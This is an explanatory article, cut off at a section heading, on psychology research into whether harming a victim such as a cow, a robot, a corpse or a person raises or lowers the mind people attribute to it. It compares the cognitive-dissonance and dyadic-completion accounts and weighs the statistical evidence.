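# Whether harming an entity increases or decreases the mind people attribute to it

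## What it means to attribute a mind, and how it is measured

Mind attribution is the judgment that something has mental capacities, such as feeling pain, making plans or being aware of its surroundings. Many psychologists call it mind perception. People make this judgment about one another and about animals, corpses, gods and machines. Harming an entity can change how much mind people attribute to it, with an increase in some experiments and a decrease in others.

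*Don't Mind Meat?* (Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment in which meat-eating students saw pictures of a cow and a sheep on grass and rated each animal's mental capacities on a seven-point scale. The students attributed slightly less mind to an animal bound for the abattoir (an average of 4.08) than to one bound for another paddock (4.30).

In *The Harm-Made Mind*, Ward, Olsen and Wegner (2013) had participants read about a robot called George. Those who read that George's caretaker regularly stabbed its sensors with a scalpel attributed more mind to George than those who read a version without the stabbing.

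The two cases differ in several ways at once, so neither refutes the other. People already think a cow has a fair amount of mind and a robot has little. The caretaker is cruel, whereas slaughter is routine. The raters also stand in different relations to the harm. The students eat meat, so they are beneficiaries, who gain from the harm. George's readers are observers, who watch or read about a harm and gain nothing from it. A person can also be the perpetrator, who does the harm, as an executioner does. These positions can overlap, since someone who hurts an animal for food both does the harm and gains from it. Still, a person's position affects what they stand to lose by admitting that the victim has a mind, so it is a sensible way to sort the evidence.

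### Experience, agency and the moral patient

Most of the vocabulary for describing how people attribute minds comes from an online survey that Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) reported in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*. They collected 2,399 completed questionnaires about 13 characters, including a baby, a five-year-old girl, adult men and women, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. Each questionnaire covered one mental capacity or personal judgment, and the respondent compared all 78 pairs of characters on it. For pain, respondents judged which character in each pair was "more capable of experiencing physical or emotional pain", using a five-point scale from "much more" for one character to "much more" for the other, with both equal at the midpoint.

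The researchers averaged the answers for each character and looked at which of the 18 capacities rose and fell together across the 13 characters. They used principal components analysis, a method that reduces many correlated ratings to a few underlying dimensions, and two dimensions came out:

- Experience, the capacity to feel: hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy.
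- Agency, the capacity to intend and act: self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought.

God scored high on agency and low on experience.

Experience accounted for 88% of the variance and agency for only 8%, but both dimensions were related to moral judgments on the same survey. Respondents' views on which character would deserve more punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. Their views on which character it would pain them more to harm correlated at 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. Gray and colleagues connected this to an old philosophical distinction between moral agents, who can do right or wrong, and moral patients, to whom someone can do right or wrong. People hold agents responsible and protect patients. George and the cow are both in the patient's position, so experience is the more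 relevant dimension here.

Experience and agency are not cleanly separate dimensions. Gray and colleagues reported loadings, which measure how strongly each capacity is related to each dimension. Hunger is related almost entirely to experience (0.97, against 0.15 for agency), but consciousness is related almost equally to both (0.71 and 0.69). The analysis also uses average ratings of 13 characters, so it describes how people distinguish kinds of beings, which need not match how they think a mind is organized. In *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) called the two-part conclusion premature. Their four studies produced three groups of capacities, which they named body, heart and mind, and each group included some capacities from experience and some from agency. Experience and agency remain the standard terms in research on harm, but a rise in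 "experience" may be little more than a rise in attributed bodily sensation.

Baseline mind is how much mind people attribute to an entity before anyone mentions harm, and it varies a good deal between entities. Macmillan's *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, a textbook figure based on the 2007 survey, shows the vegetative man as having some experience and very little agency. The blog post *How Conscious Is Your Robot?* points out that the robot Kismet scored lower on experience than the dead woman.

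The baseline also depends on what researchers tell people about the entity. Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, tested two descriptions of the robot George on 75 people before running their experiments. People rated George's capacity to feel at 3.25 out of 7 when it was described as able to detect and show emotions, and at 1.48 when it was described as having no emotional abilities. Their ratings of its capacity to think and act hardly differed (4.24 and 3.9).

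### How the rating scales work

The 2007 survey ranked characters against one another, so people may still have attributed some mind to the character they ranked last. Experiments on harm usually compare one group's view of a harmed target with another group's view of the same target unharmed, so participants rate a single target, typically from 1 to 7. In the experiments by Wieringa and colleagues, participants marked how far they agreed with statements such as "George can experience fear" and "George can make plans". Researchers then average the answers into a mind score.

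What goes into that average differs from study to study.

| Study | Target | What the mind score contains | Where pain goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues (2007) | 13 characters, in pairs | 18 capacities, analysed as experience and agency | Inside experience |
| Bastian and colleagues, abattoir study | Cow and sheep | 15 capacities, from pain and planning to seeing and hearing | Inside the score |
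| Wieringa and colleagues | Robot | Experience and agency items from the 2007 survey | Separate question |
| Küster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots* | Pictures of human and robotic faces | Seven experience items and two on consciousness, no agency | Separate question |

*The Harm-Made Mind* used another mixture, combining awareness, agency and the ability to feel pain into a general measure of mind, according to Live Science's *Don't Hurt That Robot! How Morality Muddles Perception of a Mind*. "More mind" in one paper and "less mind" in another may therefore concern partly different capacities.

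On a seven-point agreement scale, 4 is neutral, and robots mostly score below it, so when people attribute more mind to a machine, they are often just disagreeing less strongly that it has one. When Küster and Swiderska showed people a robotic face with a taser pointed at it, the average rating for its capacity to feel pain was 2.19 if the face was intact and 2.77 if it had a burn. The burn raised the score, but the typical participant still disagreed that the robot could feel pain. Chatbots get similar scores. *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots* reports a mean of 2.9 out of 7 for a chatbot named Allen on items such as "I felt that Allen had the capacity to feel pain".

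### A capacity, a state and a moral claim

A pain rating can reflect any of three beliefs about an entity: that it can feel pain (a capacity), that it is in pain (a present state), or that hurting it is wrong (moral standing, meaning whether its treatment matters morally). A patient under general anaesthetic has the capacity for pain but is not in pain, and someone who doesn't believe a robot can feel pain may still think it wrong to smash it because it belongs to somebody else.

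Harm experiments are especially prone to mixing capacity with state. Participants read about or see an injury, then rate whether the victim can feel pain. Those who think "that must hurt" can express it only through that rating. Researchers mix the two as well. Küster and Swiderska measured perceived capacity for pain but described harmed avatars as "experiencing more pain" than unharmed ones. They did include a separate list of 14 emotions, such as confusion and distress, that participants could ascribe to the face, which is closer to a measure of state. Most studies have no such list. If harm mainly changes beliefs about the victim's state, the finding is much less surprising, because it mainly shows that people think injured things hurt.

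Moral standing also has to be measured separately. In a separate study by Bastian and colleagues, participants rated 32 animals on ten mental capacities and on how morally wrong it would be to eat each one. The two ratings correlated at 0.80. This correlation is strong, but a participant can still change one rating without changing the other, and it doesn't show which belief came first. The 2007 survey is a weaker measure of moral standing because its question about harm concerned the respondent's own discomfort. Tanibe and colleagues (2017), in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, objected that it was unclear what "harming" something incapable of pain would mean. They asked instead about reluctance to do specific things to a robot, such as throwing it away.

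Researchers use "dehumanisation" in two ways, so a study that finds more of it does not necessarily show less mind attribution. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012), in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, use it to mean denying mental states to others, which amounts to a low or lowered mind score. Others use it to mean denying someone human qualities more broadly, or treating them as an object, and measure it separately. Küster and Swiderska did so with five items about treatment as an object or as a means to an end. When they replaced the taser with a hand offering a flower, dehumanisation fell clearly, but the mind score showed no reliable change. Items like these may partly measure how the attacker treats the victim rather than how the participant sees the victim.

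### Floors, ceilings and doubts about self-report

On a scale from 1 to 7, harm can hardly lower a rating that is already near 1. This is a floor effect, and a ceiling effect is the same problem at the top of the scale. The George without emotions started at 1.48 for feeling, so even if every participant rated it 1 after harm, the average could drop by only 0.48. Küster and Swiderska raise this problem about *The Harm-Made Mind*, where harm increased the mind people attributed to unconscious victims and decreased the mind they attributed to fully conscious human victims. Ratings of the unconscious victims may have started too low to fall much, and ratings of the conscious ones too high to rise much.

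The floor of a scale can hide a drop in ratings, and it can also produce a false rise. Suppose ten readers all start at 1, the lowest rating, and a story inclines five of them to go up a point and the other five to go down a point. The second five can't go any lower, so the average rises by half a point even though the two inclinations cancel exactly. Nobody has shown that this explains the robot findings, but it is a reason to put more trust in results from the middle of the scale, such as those for the cow, whose rating of 4.30 could have moved either way.

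Other criticisms concern the questions themselves. *The human-robot interaction scale database* (Saad, Roesler and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 1,464 conference papers on human-robot interaction from 2015 to 2021. Of the 889 that used rating scales, 92% relied on custom ones that researchers had invented or altered without validating them. Results from such scales are hard to compare, and it is often unclear whether they measure what the researcher intended. According to the expert review in the HRI Scale Database (2025), nobody compared the 2007 survey with a previously validated measure.

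Some items also fit machines badly. Hunger is the purest marker of experience in the 2007 data, and almost no one thinks a robot gets hungry. Takahashi, Ban and Asada (2016), in *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception*, argue that people sometimes sense a mind in a non-living thing without thinking it has biological capacities like hunger. A questionnaire full of those capacities would then understate what people perceive. They instead used a semantic differential, which asks respondents to place the target between pairs of opposed adjectives, and found two dimensions, emotion and intelligence, that roughly matched experience and agency.

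Ratings could also overstate how much mind people attribute to a robot. A reader who is disgusted by George's caretaker might mark "can feel pain" a little higher to condemn him, without believing anything new about robots. Researchers cannot tell from the rating alone whether the reader is reporting a belief or expressing disapproval.

### Direct and indirect effects

Many of these studies go beyond asking whether harm changes mind attribution and ask how. The usual tool is mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a manipulation into a part that runs statistically through some third variable, the mediator, and a part that does not. The part that runs through the mediator is the indirect effect. With ordinary linear regressions the pieces add up:

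$$\text{total effect} = \text{direct effect} + \sum_i (a_i \times b_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the effect of the manipulation on mediator $i$, and $b_i$ is the effect of that mediator on the outcome when the manipulation and the other mediators stay fixed.

Küster and Swiderska tested whether a burn on the face changed the mind score through two mediators, perceived capacity for pain and the participant's empathy. The indirect effect was 0.30 through pain and 0.25 through empathy, for a total of 0.54 (the small mismatch is due to rounding). Based on the midpoints of their confidence intervals, the total effect was about 0.50 and the direct effect about −0.05. So the burn raised the mind score by roughly half a point, and perceived pain and empathy statistically accounted for all of that increase.

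The direct and indirect effects can also have opposite signs. If harm raises perceived pain by 0.5 points, and each extra point of pain goes with 0.6 points more attributed mind, the indirect effect is +0.3. If the direct effect is −0.3, the total is zero, and a researcher who looked only at the total would conclude that harm has no effect.

Participants were randomly assigned to see a burn or not, so the burn did cause the differences between the groups. Perceived pain was not randomly assigned, so an indirect effect through it does not establish that seeing pain makes people see a mind. Participants who had already attributed more mind to the face may have inferred that it could feel pain, or sympathetic participants may give high ratings on every question. Pain is also one of the 18 capacities in the 2007 survey, with a loading of 0.89 on experience, so a pain rating and an experience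 score are almost certain to be strongly related even when a researcher measures them separately. Küster and Swiderska acknowledge that experimental control over pain and empathy was outside the scope of their study. A proper test would change perceived pain directly, for example by telling half the participants that damage to the robot's sensors sends no signal, and then check whether harm still raised the mind score. However, the same information might make the robot seem more mindless for other reasons.

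## Why harm might lower or raise the mind people see

Psychologists usually explain these opposite results with two theories, which both rely on the premise that people think hurting something is wrong only if it can suffer. They use cognitive dissonance to explain why meat eaters attribute less mind to a cow bound for slaughter. Someone who would like eating beef to be acceptable can justify it by concluding that cows don't suffer much. Dyadic completion is used to explain why readers attribute more mind to a stabbed robot, since they may feel sure that the stabbing is wrong and conclude from this that the robot can suffer.

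### Cognitive dissonance

In 1957, the social psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in his theory of cognitive dissonance that people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their behavior, and that this discomfort motivates them to change something. A smoker who learns that smoking causes cancer can quit, but may find it easier to decide that the evidence is weak.

Meat eaters face a similar clash, since most of them like animals and dislike seeing them hurt. Psychologists call this the meat paradox. Bastian and colleagues argued that meat eaters ease it through mind denial, which means attributing less mind to a being because admitting its mind would make its treatment uncomfortable. Applied to any kind of harm, the account has four steps:

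1. I object to harming things that have minds.
2. I cause harm to this thing, or I profit from it.
3. I am not going to stop.
4. So I lower my estimate of its mind, and I feel better.

Nobody has to think this through consciously, and a person who noticed the last step would probably find that it stopped working.

Beliefs about an entity's mind are convenient to change. People base moral worth largely on mental capacities, so killing a cow seems less wrong to them if they think it has less of a mind. Few people know much about what a cow feels, so they can also revise their estimate of its mind without contradicting anything they have seen.

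Festinger's theory doesn't explain why inconsistency is unpleasant. Bastian and colleagues rely on a later version, the action-based model of Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones, in which inconsistency is unpleasant because it interferes with action. Someone who keeps thinking about how a cow was slaughtered will have trouble enjoying a steak, and attributing less mind to the cow makes eating the steak easier. Bastian and Loughnan (2017), in *Resolving the Meat-Paradox*, argued that attempts to resolve dissonance can shape whole societies, so that morally troublesome behaviour comes to seem ordinary.

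Tan, Bastian and Smillie (2024), in *Meating of the Minds*, break this account into a goal to keep eating meat, a goal not to harm animals, and the conflict between them. If they are right, a stronger commitment to either goal should produce more conflict and therefore more mind denial. Among people who go on eating meat, those who care most about animals should then deny a cow's mind most strongly when reminded of its slaughter. One would expect the reverse if meat eaters were merely callous. Tan and colleagues' results supported the prediction about commitment to meat better than the one about concern for animals. They also point out that the evidence for dissonance is always indirect.

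Bastian and colleagues also draw on Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement, which describes how ordinary people switch off the self-condemnation that normally restrains them. They can use euphemisms, tell themselves they were following orders, or dehumanise the victim. In Festinger's theory, people feel discomfort and then change their beliefs to relieve it, whereas people who disengage morally may do so in advance and never feel the discomfort. An executioner, for example, may have thought of inmates as less than human long before his first execution. Researchers therefore can't tell from a low mind rating alone whether the rater is relieving guilt or never felt any.

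People should deny a victim's mind only under certain conditions. They must first see some mind in the victim, because breaking a rock doesn't violate any rule about minds. They must also be involved in the harm, and Bastian and colleagues expect the most denial from people who feel responsible for it. They also need a reason to continue, since someone willing to give up meat, for example, can end the conflict that way. If the harm is already over, the wish to think well of themselves can motivate denial instead. Gray and colleagues (2012) describe people who rationalise a harm afterwards by denying the victim's mind. Even then, the discomfort may be faint until something makes the harm hard to ignore, such as a mention of the abattoir or a meal about to arrive.

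People can also cope by avoiding the connection between pork and pigs or by insisting that meat is necessary for health, and many just feel bad and eat it anyway. This makes the theory hard to refute, because a meat eater who doesn't lower their rating of a cow's mind may have coped in another way.

The word "abattoir" may also lower ratings without causing discomfort, by leading people to think of the cow as food, since people think of food animals as having simpler minds. Among the 32 animals in the survey by Bastian and colleagues, the ones that participants were more willing to eat got lower mind ratings (a correlation of −0.42). To separate this explanation from dissonance, researchers have to keep the description of the animal the same and change only the rater's stake in the harm. Bastian and colleagues tried this in another study by having some participants expect to eat meat shortly,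 and found more mind denial in that group.

### Dyadic completion

Gray and colleagues argued in 2012 that people recognise wrongdoing with a mental template, much as they recognise dogs. Most people picture a dog with four legs, fur, a tail and a bark, even though they know that some dogs are hairless or silent. The template for a wrong is a pair, or dyad: an agent who intends harm and a patient who suffers it. When people see only one member of the pair, they supply the other. Gray and colleagues compare this to the Kanizsa triangle, a drawing of three discs with wedges missing, in which viewers see a triangle that nobody drew. In the case of the robot, the steps are:

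1. People judge wrongs against a template of an intentional agent and a suffering patient.
2. They see someone who looks like a wrongdoer, such as a caretaker with a scalpel.
3. Half of the template is now full, so they supply a patient, and the robot is the obvious candidate.
4. Patients suffer, so people credit the robot with experience, above all with the capacity for pain.

Wieringa and colleagues describe a further step, in which people who have attributed pain to a victim then attribute other mental capacities to it. In *The Harm-Made Mind*, Ward, Olsen and Wegner call the whole process an intuitive error, since people assume that if harm has occurred, someone must have felt it. Adrian Ward put the causal claim more boldly, saying "Minds don't create morality, morality creates minds" in the Association for Psychological Science press release *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses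 That Are Targets of Harm*.

People can also complete the dyad by inferring an agent when they see a victim. Gray and colleagues mention a case from the animal trials of medieval France in which people found a pig next to a dead child, then tried and hanged the pig.

Schein and Gray (2016), in *Moralization and Harmification*, describe a feedback loop in which seeing an act as harmful makes it seem wrong, which then makes it seem more harmful. Slight unease about the stabbing may start the loop and leave a reader fairly convinced that the robot suffers, but the loop never starts for a reader who sees only damaged equipment. If so, a small rise in the average mind score could come from a minority of readers who changed their view a lot.

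Gray and colleagues connect dyadic completion to moral typecasting. They argue that people cast others as either agents or patients and have trouble seeing anyone as both. Heroes and villains seem less sensitive to pain, and victims seem less blameworthy. Harm should therefore lead people to attribute more experience and less agency to a victim. For a robot, which starts low on experience, the gain could outweigh the loss. A healthy adult already rates high on both, so experience can rise only a little while agency can fall a lot, and an overall mind score that includes agency could drop. This might explain, without appealing to guilt, why harm lowered the ratings of fully conscious victims in *The Harm-Made Mind*.

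According to Wieringa and colleagues, however, participants in the original experiments attributed more agency as well as more experience to the unconscious victims, which typecasting doesn't predict. Typecasting also implies that harmful agents should seem especially capable of intention, but *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* (2020) found that people dehumanised robots that did harm.

### Objections to the moral template

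Gray and colleagues claim that people understand every moral wrong as one mind harming another, and most of the criticism concerns whether this is true of every wrong. Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others count five moral domains: harm, fairness, loyalty to the group, respect for authority, and purity. Many people think it is wrong to burn a flag or break a food taboo, although neither act has an obvious victim.

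Gray and colleagues reply that people see victims anyway. In one study, participants, including conservatives, identified victims for violations in all five domains. In another, participants read about someone burning a flag. Some then rated how painful it would be to stub a toe or cut a finger, while others rated how gross they found vinegar and sardines. Those who judged the burning more immoral gave higher ratings for pain but not for grossness, which makes a general bad mood an unlikely explanation. But this is only a correlation, and people who moralise readily may also be more sensitive to pain.

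Schein and Gray argue that people perceive the harm intuitively, though a sceptic could still suspect that people condemn first and invent a victim afterwards to justify themselves. In an experiment that Wieringa and colleagues cite, people saw more victims in supposedly harmless wrongs when they had to answer quickly than when they had time to think, which gives some support to Schein and Gray's view.

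Haidt's work on moral dumbfounding is a harder problem for the theory. People who hear about a brother and sister who enjoy having sex and use protection still condemn them, even after running out of harms to name. Gray and colleagues compare these people to a visitor on the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway, who is terrified despite knowing it is safe. They argue that people can keep an intuition of harm after explicitly ruling harm out. The comparison is fair, but if both naming a victim and denying one count as support for the theory, then asking people about victims no longer tests it. Testing it requires indirect measures such as the toe-stubbing question.

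Honour killings seem to contradict the template in the opposite way, because the victim clearly suffers but the killers see no wrong. A family murders a daughter after she is raped and celebrates her death. Gray and colleagues answer that the killers perceive a harm to the family, which can no longer marry her off and must keep supporting her, and that they deny she has a mind, which makes the killing easier. They add that many people in these cultures are appalled by such killings. Their answer relies on mind denial, so the main proponents of dyadic completion already accept that people with a stake in a harm may see less mind in its victim.

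The harm-made mind doesn't depend on the template fitting every wrong. Stabbing is a standard case of harm, and Haidt also counts harm as a moral domain. A critic could accept that people infer a victim when something is stabbed but deny that they infer one when a flag is burned.

### Inference and empathy as simpler explanations

Readers of the robot story may just be drawing a sensible inference. Why would anyone torture a thing that can't feel? The caretaker presumably knows the robot well, so his behaviour is evidence about it. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that there is a 5% chance that the robot can feel, and that such an attack is twice as likely if it can. By Bayes' rule, the odds double:

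$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times 2 = \frac{0.10}{0.95}$$

The new probability is about 9.5%. This reader has used no moral template and made no error.

How well this explanation works depends on the attacker's motive. In the original story, which Wieringa and colleagues reused in their first experiment, the caretaker stabs the robot because he envies its creator. A jealous colleague might do that to any valuable machine, so the attack reveals little about whether the robot has feelings. In their second experiment, the attacker is the creator himself, who is bored with keeping the robot running. He clearly knows that his actions harm it, which suggests much more strongly that the robot can suffer. Ratings of the robot's capacity for pain rose in both experiments, so the attacker's apparent knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

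The inference makes it harder to explain the result for the corpse in *The Harm-Made Mind*. People already know that a corpse feels nothing, and seeing someone mutilate one gives them no reason to reconsider, yet they also attributed more mind to the corpse when it was harmed.

Studies of kindness don't help much to decide between the explanations. In *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, Tanibe and colleagues attribute a rise in perceived experience to dyadic completion, with a helper in place of the wrongdoer. But people could infer that a robot has feelings from the fact that someone helps it, just as they could from the fact that someone tortures it. A better test would be a story in which the attacker says that the robot feels nothing and smashes it only to spite its owner. If readers were relying on the attacker's beliefs, their ratings of the robot's experience shouldn't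 rise, whereas dyadic completion should still raise them because the attacker is still malicious.

Empathy could also explain why harm raises the mind people see. An onlooker who winces at a wound may give higher mind ratings to anything with a face. In Küster and Swiderska's experiment, the burn raised the mind score, while replacing the taser with a flower made no reliable difference. This fits empathy better than a theory about wrongdoers, but it doesn't refute dyadic completion, because someone offering a flower is also a moral agent and a kind act also has a recipient. Every picture included one of these gestures, so the experiment can't show how a burn would affect the score with no agent present.

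The empathy explanation doesn't easily account for accidents. A robot that falls down the stairs may be as badly damaged as one that someone attacks, but Wieringa and colleagues note that unintentional harm doesn't affect mind attribution the way intentional harm does. Readers of the written stories also see no wound, although they can imagine one. Empathy probably explains much of the effect in pictures of injured faces, and intention seems to matter more in the stories. Gray and colleagues point out that disgust and attention to the body tend to reduce the mind people perceive, so a wound could even lower the ratings, especially if it is gruesome.

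### What each account predicts

In the table below, a low baseline means something like a robot or a corpse, and a high baseline means a healthy adult. A cow is in between, but people see enough mind in it to be able to deny some. The possible drop in agency comes from moral typecasting.

| Person and victim | Cognitive dissonance | Dyadic completion | Inference from the attack | Empathy with injury |
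|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer, low baseline | No change | Rise | Rise, if the attacker seems to know the victim | Rise, if the injury is visible |
| Observer, high baseline | No change, unless the observer feels complicit | Little change in experience; agency may fall | Little change | Small rise at most |
| Beneficiary, low baseline | Little change | Rise, if the beneficiary sees a wrongdoer | No change, if profit explains the harm | Rise, if the injury is visible |
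| Beneficiary, high baseline | Fall | Little change in experience; agency may fall | No change | Small rise at most |
| Perpetrator, low baseline | Little change | Rise, if perpetrators think their own act is wrong | No change, since perpetrators know their own reasons | Rise, if the injury is visible |
| Perpetrator, high baseline | Fall | Little change in experience; agency may fall | No change | Small rise at most |

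Dissonance and dyadic completion mostly apply to different people. People who read about George have nothing to excuse, and people who eat beef probably don't see the slaughterman as a wrongdoer, so nothing triggers dyadic completion. Both theories can therefore be true of these two cases.

Neither dissonance nor dyadic completion alone explains why harm lowered observers' ratings of a fully conscious victim. Typecasting might explain it, or the observers may have felt involved after all. Gray and colleagues note that studies of victim-blaming often make participants uncomfortable or complicit, and they cite one in which participants blamed a victim only when they themselves were responsible for the suffering. The same discomfort could also lead people to deny a victim a mind, though that isn't the same as blaming it.

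The theories do contradict each other when a person with a stake in the harm also thinks it is wrong, and the victim's baseline is neither very low nor very high. Suppose a man kicks his robot dog and feels a twinge of guilt. Because he sees himself as a wrongdoer, dyadic completion should make the dog seem more able to suffer, but he also has a motive to decide that it can't suffer. Both effects could occur in turn. He might first see the dog as a victim with a mind, feel uncomfortable about that, and then deny that it has one. Wieringa and colleagues suggest a similar sequence even for people who only read about the harm, with an automatic reaction followed by a rationalisation. In that case, the man's rating would depend on when a researcher asked for it. It might rise if he answered quickly, and fall or stay the same if he answered after some reflection.

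## Experiments with people who watch the harm

People who only watch or read about a harm have no actions of their own to excuse, so they have little reason to deny the victim's mind to reduce cognitive dissonance. If people infer a suffering victim when they see a wrongdoer, the effect should be clearest in these observers. Most experiments on observers use a vignette (a short written story) or a picture, and randomly assign each participant to a version with or without harm.

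### A patient, a robot and a corpse

*The Harm-Made Mind* reports five vignette experiments. The first was about Ann, a patient in a permanent vegetative state. Participants read that she didn't respond to stimuli, couldn't feel pain and would probably never recover. In one version, her nurse looked after her properly. In the second, as Live Science describes it, the nurse unplugged Ann's food supply every night, hoping to starve her, because a distant relative named in Ann's will had promised the nurse money. Participants who read the second version attributed more mind to Ann.

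This is hard to explain as a sensible inference from the nurse's behaviour. She wants Ann dead for the money and would want that whether or not Ann could feel anything, so her plan isn't evidence about Ann's mind. Participants had also just read that Ann couldn't feel pain. Some may not have believed it, but random assignment should have spread them evenly across the two groups.

However, the two versions differ in more than the harm. Only the starvation version includes a will and a relative, and these details might remind readers that Ann once had a family, property and plans. A fairer comparison would include them in both versions, for example by having the relative pay the nurse a bonus for looking after Ann well.

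The researchers used the same design for George the robot. In the harmless version, the caretaker regularly re-oiled George's circuits instead of stabbing its sensors. All participants read that George could detect and show emotions such as happiness, surprise and fear. Wieringa and colleagues suspected that this description had made the effect larger, but they found no good evidence of this in their own experiments.

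In the story about the corpse, a mortician violated the body, and readers again attributed more mind to the victim. This higher rating is hard to interpret. Some participants may believe that the dead live on in some form. Others may be thinking of the person who died, whose wishes the mortician can still violate. Neither thought implies that a dead body can feel, but a disturbing story could prompt either one and raise the score.

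According to the Association for Psychological Science press release, people attributed more emotion, hunger, self-control and planning to harmed victims, as well as more pain. The researchers attribute these broader increases to perceived pain, but a victim needs only the ability to suffer, not self-control or the ability to plan. Participants who feel sorry for George may raise all their ratings slightly, and a mediation analysis can't rule this out.

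According to Wieringa and colleagues, the smallest effect in the original paper was Cohen's *d* of 0.38. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual ratings vary:

$$d = \frac{M_{\text{harm}} - M_{\text{no harm}}}{SD}$$

The smallest effect was a *d* of 0.38. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the harmful version will attribute more mind to the victim than a randomly chosen reader of the harmless version about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if harm had no effect. For this effect, then, the two groups' ratings overlap a great deal.

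### The conscious victim

The fifth experiment had the opposite result. Participants read about Sharon, a fully conscious adult whose boss either physically abused her or behaved normally. Those who read about the abuse thought Sharon was less aware and less able to feel pain.

Ward, Olsen and Wegner reconciled the results by proposing that harm reduces the mind people attribute to a victim who clearly has one, and increases it for a victim whose mind is absent or doubtful. If so, harm should make no difference at some threshold in between, and Live Science reports that they suggested looking for it.

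Moral typecasting implies that victims should seem more sensitive to pain, so it doesn't explain why Sharon seemed less able to feel it. Cognitive dissonance could explain the drop only if readers felt involved in what her boss did. Ward and his co-authors suggested that readers dehumanised Sharon. This explanation connects the result to earlier research on victims, but it doesn't explain why people with no stake in the abuse would dehumanise her.

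Sharon and Ann also differ in more than baseline mind. Sharon can argue, resign or call the police, while Ann can do nothing. Readers who wonder why Sharon stays in her job might conclude that she is unusually tough and feels less pain than most people. To show that baseline matters, researchers would have to describe the same attack on victims with different baselines in a single experiment and find a statistical interaction, meaning that the attack's effect depends on the victim.

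Floor and ceiling effects could also produce the whole pattern. If violent stories just made ratings more scattered, George's low scores would go up and Sharon's high scores would go down, so the direction of the change would appear to depend on the baseline.

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the Sharon experiment. Wieringa and colleagues repeated only the robot experiment. The claim that harm reduces the mind observers see in a conscious victim therefore depends heavily on one experiment with one story.

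### Injured faces

Pictures make it easier to give different victims the same injury. In *Avatars in Pain*, Swiderska and Küster (2018) showed people images of robotic and human-like faces with or without a facial wound. The wound raised ratings of experience and agency for both kinds of face, regardless of how much mind people attributed to the unwounded version. If harm reduced the mind people attribute to beings that clearly have one, the human-like faces should have received lower ratings when wounded.

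Participants attributed more mind to these faces without reading a story about a greedy nurse or an envious caretaker. Swiderska and Küster concluded that harm may raise mind ratings even when it looks unintentional, as long as it looks painful. In the written stories, by contrast, accidental harm didn't have the same effect as deliberate harm.

Perceived pain statistically accounted for the higher experience ratings, while pain and empathy together accounted for the higher agency ratings. The association between empathy and agency is odd, since feeling sorry for someone has little to do with whether they can plan. Again, this would be expected if sympathetic participants gave higher ratings on every question.

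In their 2020 experiment, Küster and Swiderska added a hand to the picture, which either pointed a taser at the face or offered it a flower. The face was human or robotic, and burned or unburned, which made eight pictures in total. Each of the 253 participants saw one picture, so about 32 people rated each. Both faces had the same neutral expression, so a grimace can't explain any difference between them. The average mind scores, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

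| Face | Gesture | Unburned | Burned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic | Taser | 2.00 | 2.28 | +0.28 |
| Robotic | Flower | 2.26 | 2.42 | +0.16 |
| Human | Taser | 4.19 | 4.42 | +0.23 |
| Human | Flower | 4.05 | 5.37 | +1.32 |

Averaged over the two gestures, the burn raised the robot's score from 2.13 to 2.35 and the human's from about 4.12 to 4.90. Across all the pictures, this comes to about half a point, whereas having a human face was worth about 2.3 points. Küster and Swiderska express the same contrast as partial eta squared, which compares the variation associated with one factor to the variation that remains among people who saw the same picture:

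$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{effect}}}{SS_{\text{effect}} + SS_{\text{error}}}$$

*SS* is the sum of squares, a measure of variation. It was 0.03 for the burn and 0.37 for the type of face, so what the victim looked like mattered far more than whether it was hurt.

Küster and Swiderska describe the result as a harm-made mind effect for both kinds of face. They found a reliable effect of the burn overall (*p* = .01) and no reliable difference between its effects on the two faces (*p* = .139). But about two-thirds of the overall effect comes from one row of the table, the human offered a flower. The robot's increase is only 0.22, and its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is about 0.24 if the groups were equal in size. The robot's scores alone are therefore weak evidence that harm raised the mind people saw. The robot's increase corresponds to a *d* of about 0.16,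 less than half the smallest effect in *The Harm-Made Mind*.

The evidence is better for the human face. Its score rose by 0.78, well over twice the standard error, and started near the middle of the scale, where it could have moved either way. The ratings also didn't become noticeably more scattered after the burn, so the limits of the scale can't easily explain the increase. For the robot threatened with a taser, the standard deviation rose from 1.08 to 1.60 after the burn. A few participants may have changed their ratings a lot while most still thought the robot had almost no mind.

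This experiment does not refute the Sharon result. The picture most like her story is the human threatened with a taser, where the burn raised the score by only 0.23. With about 32 people per picture, the margin of error is almost ±0.9 points, so the data are compatible with a fall of half a point. The human face was also a computer-generated avatar. Küster and Swiderska acknowledge that participants may have seen it as another artificial character, which would help explain its middling score. The two results would be consistent if harm reduces attributed mind only when the baseline score is at least 5 or 6.

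Still, baseline mind probably doesn't determine the direction by itself. In the study by Bastian and colleagues, the cow scored 4.30 when it was going to a paddock, close to the unburned human face's 4.12. The prospect of slaughter lowered the cow's score among people who eat meat, while the burn raised the face's score among people who had nothing to gain from it. The two scales contain different questions, and a cow differs from a face in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that the rater's stake in the harm also matters.

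The burn may also have changed beliefs about what the face was feeling at that moment. Participants rated how strongly they attributed to it emotions such as distress and confusion, and the burn raised this rating by about 0.83 points for the human and 0.29 for the robot. These increases are about as large as those in the mind score. The mind score may also partly reflect beliefs about the face's present state.

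### Whether malice matters

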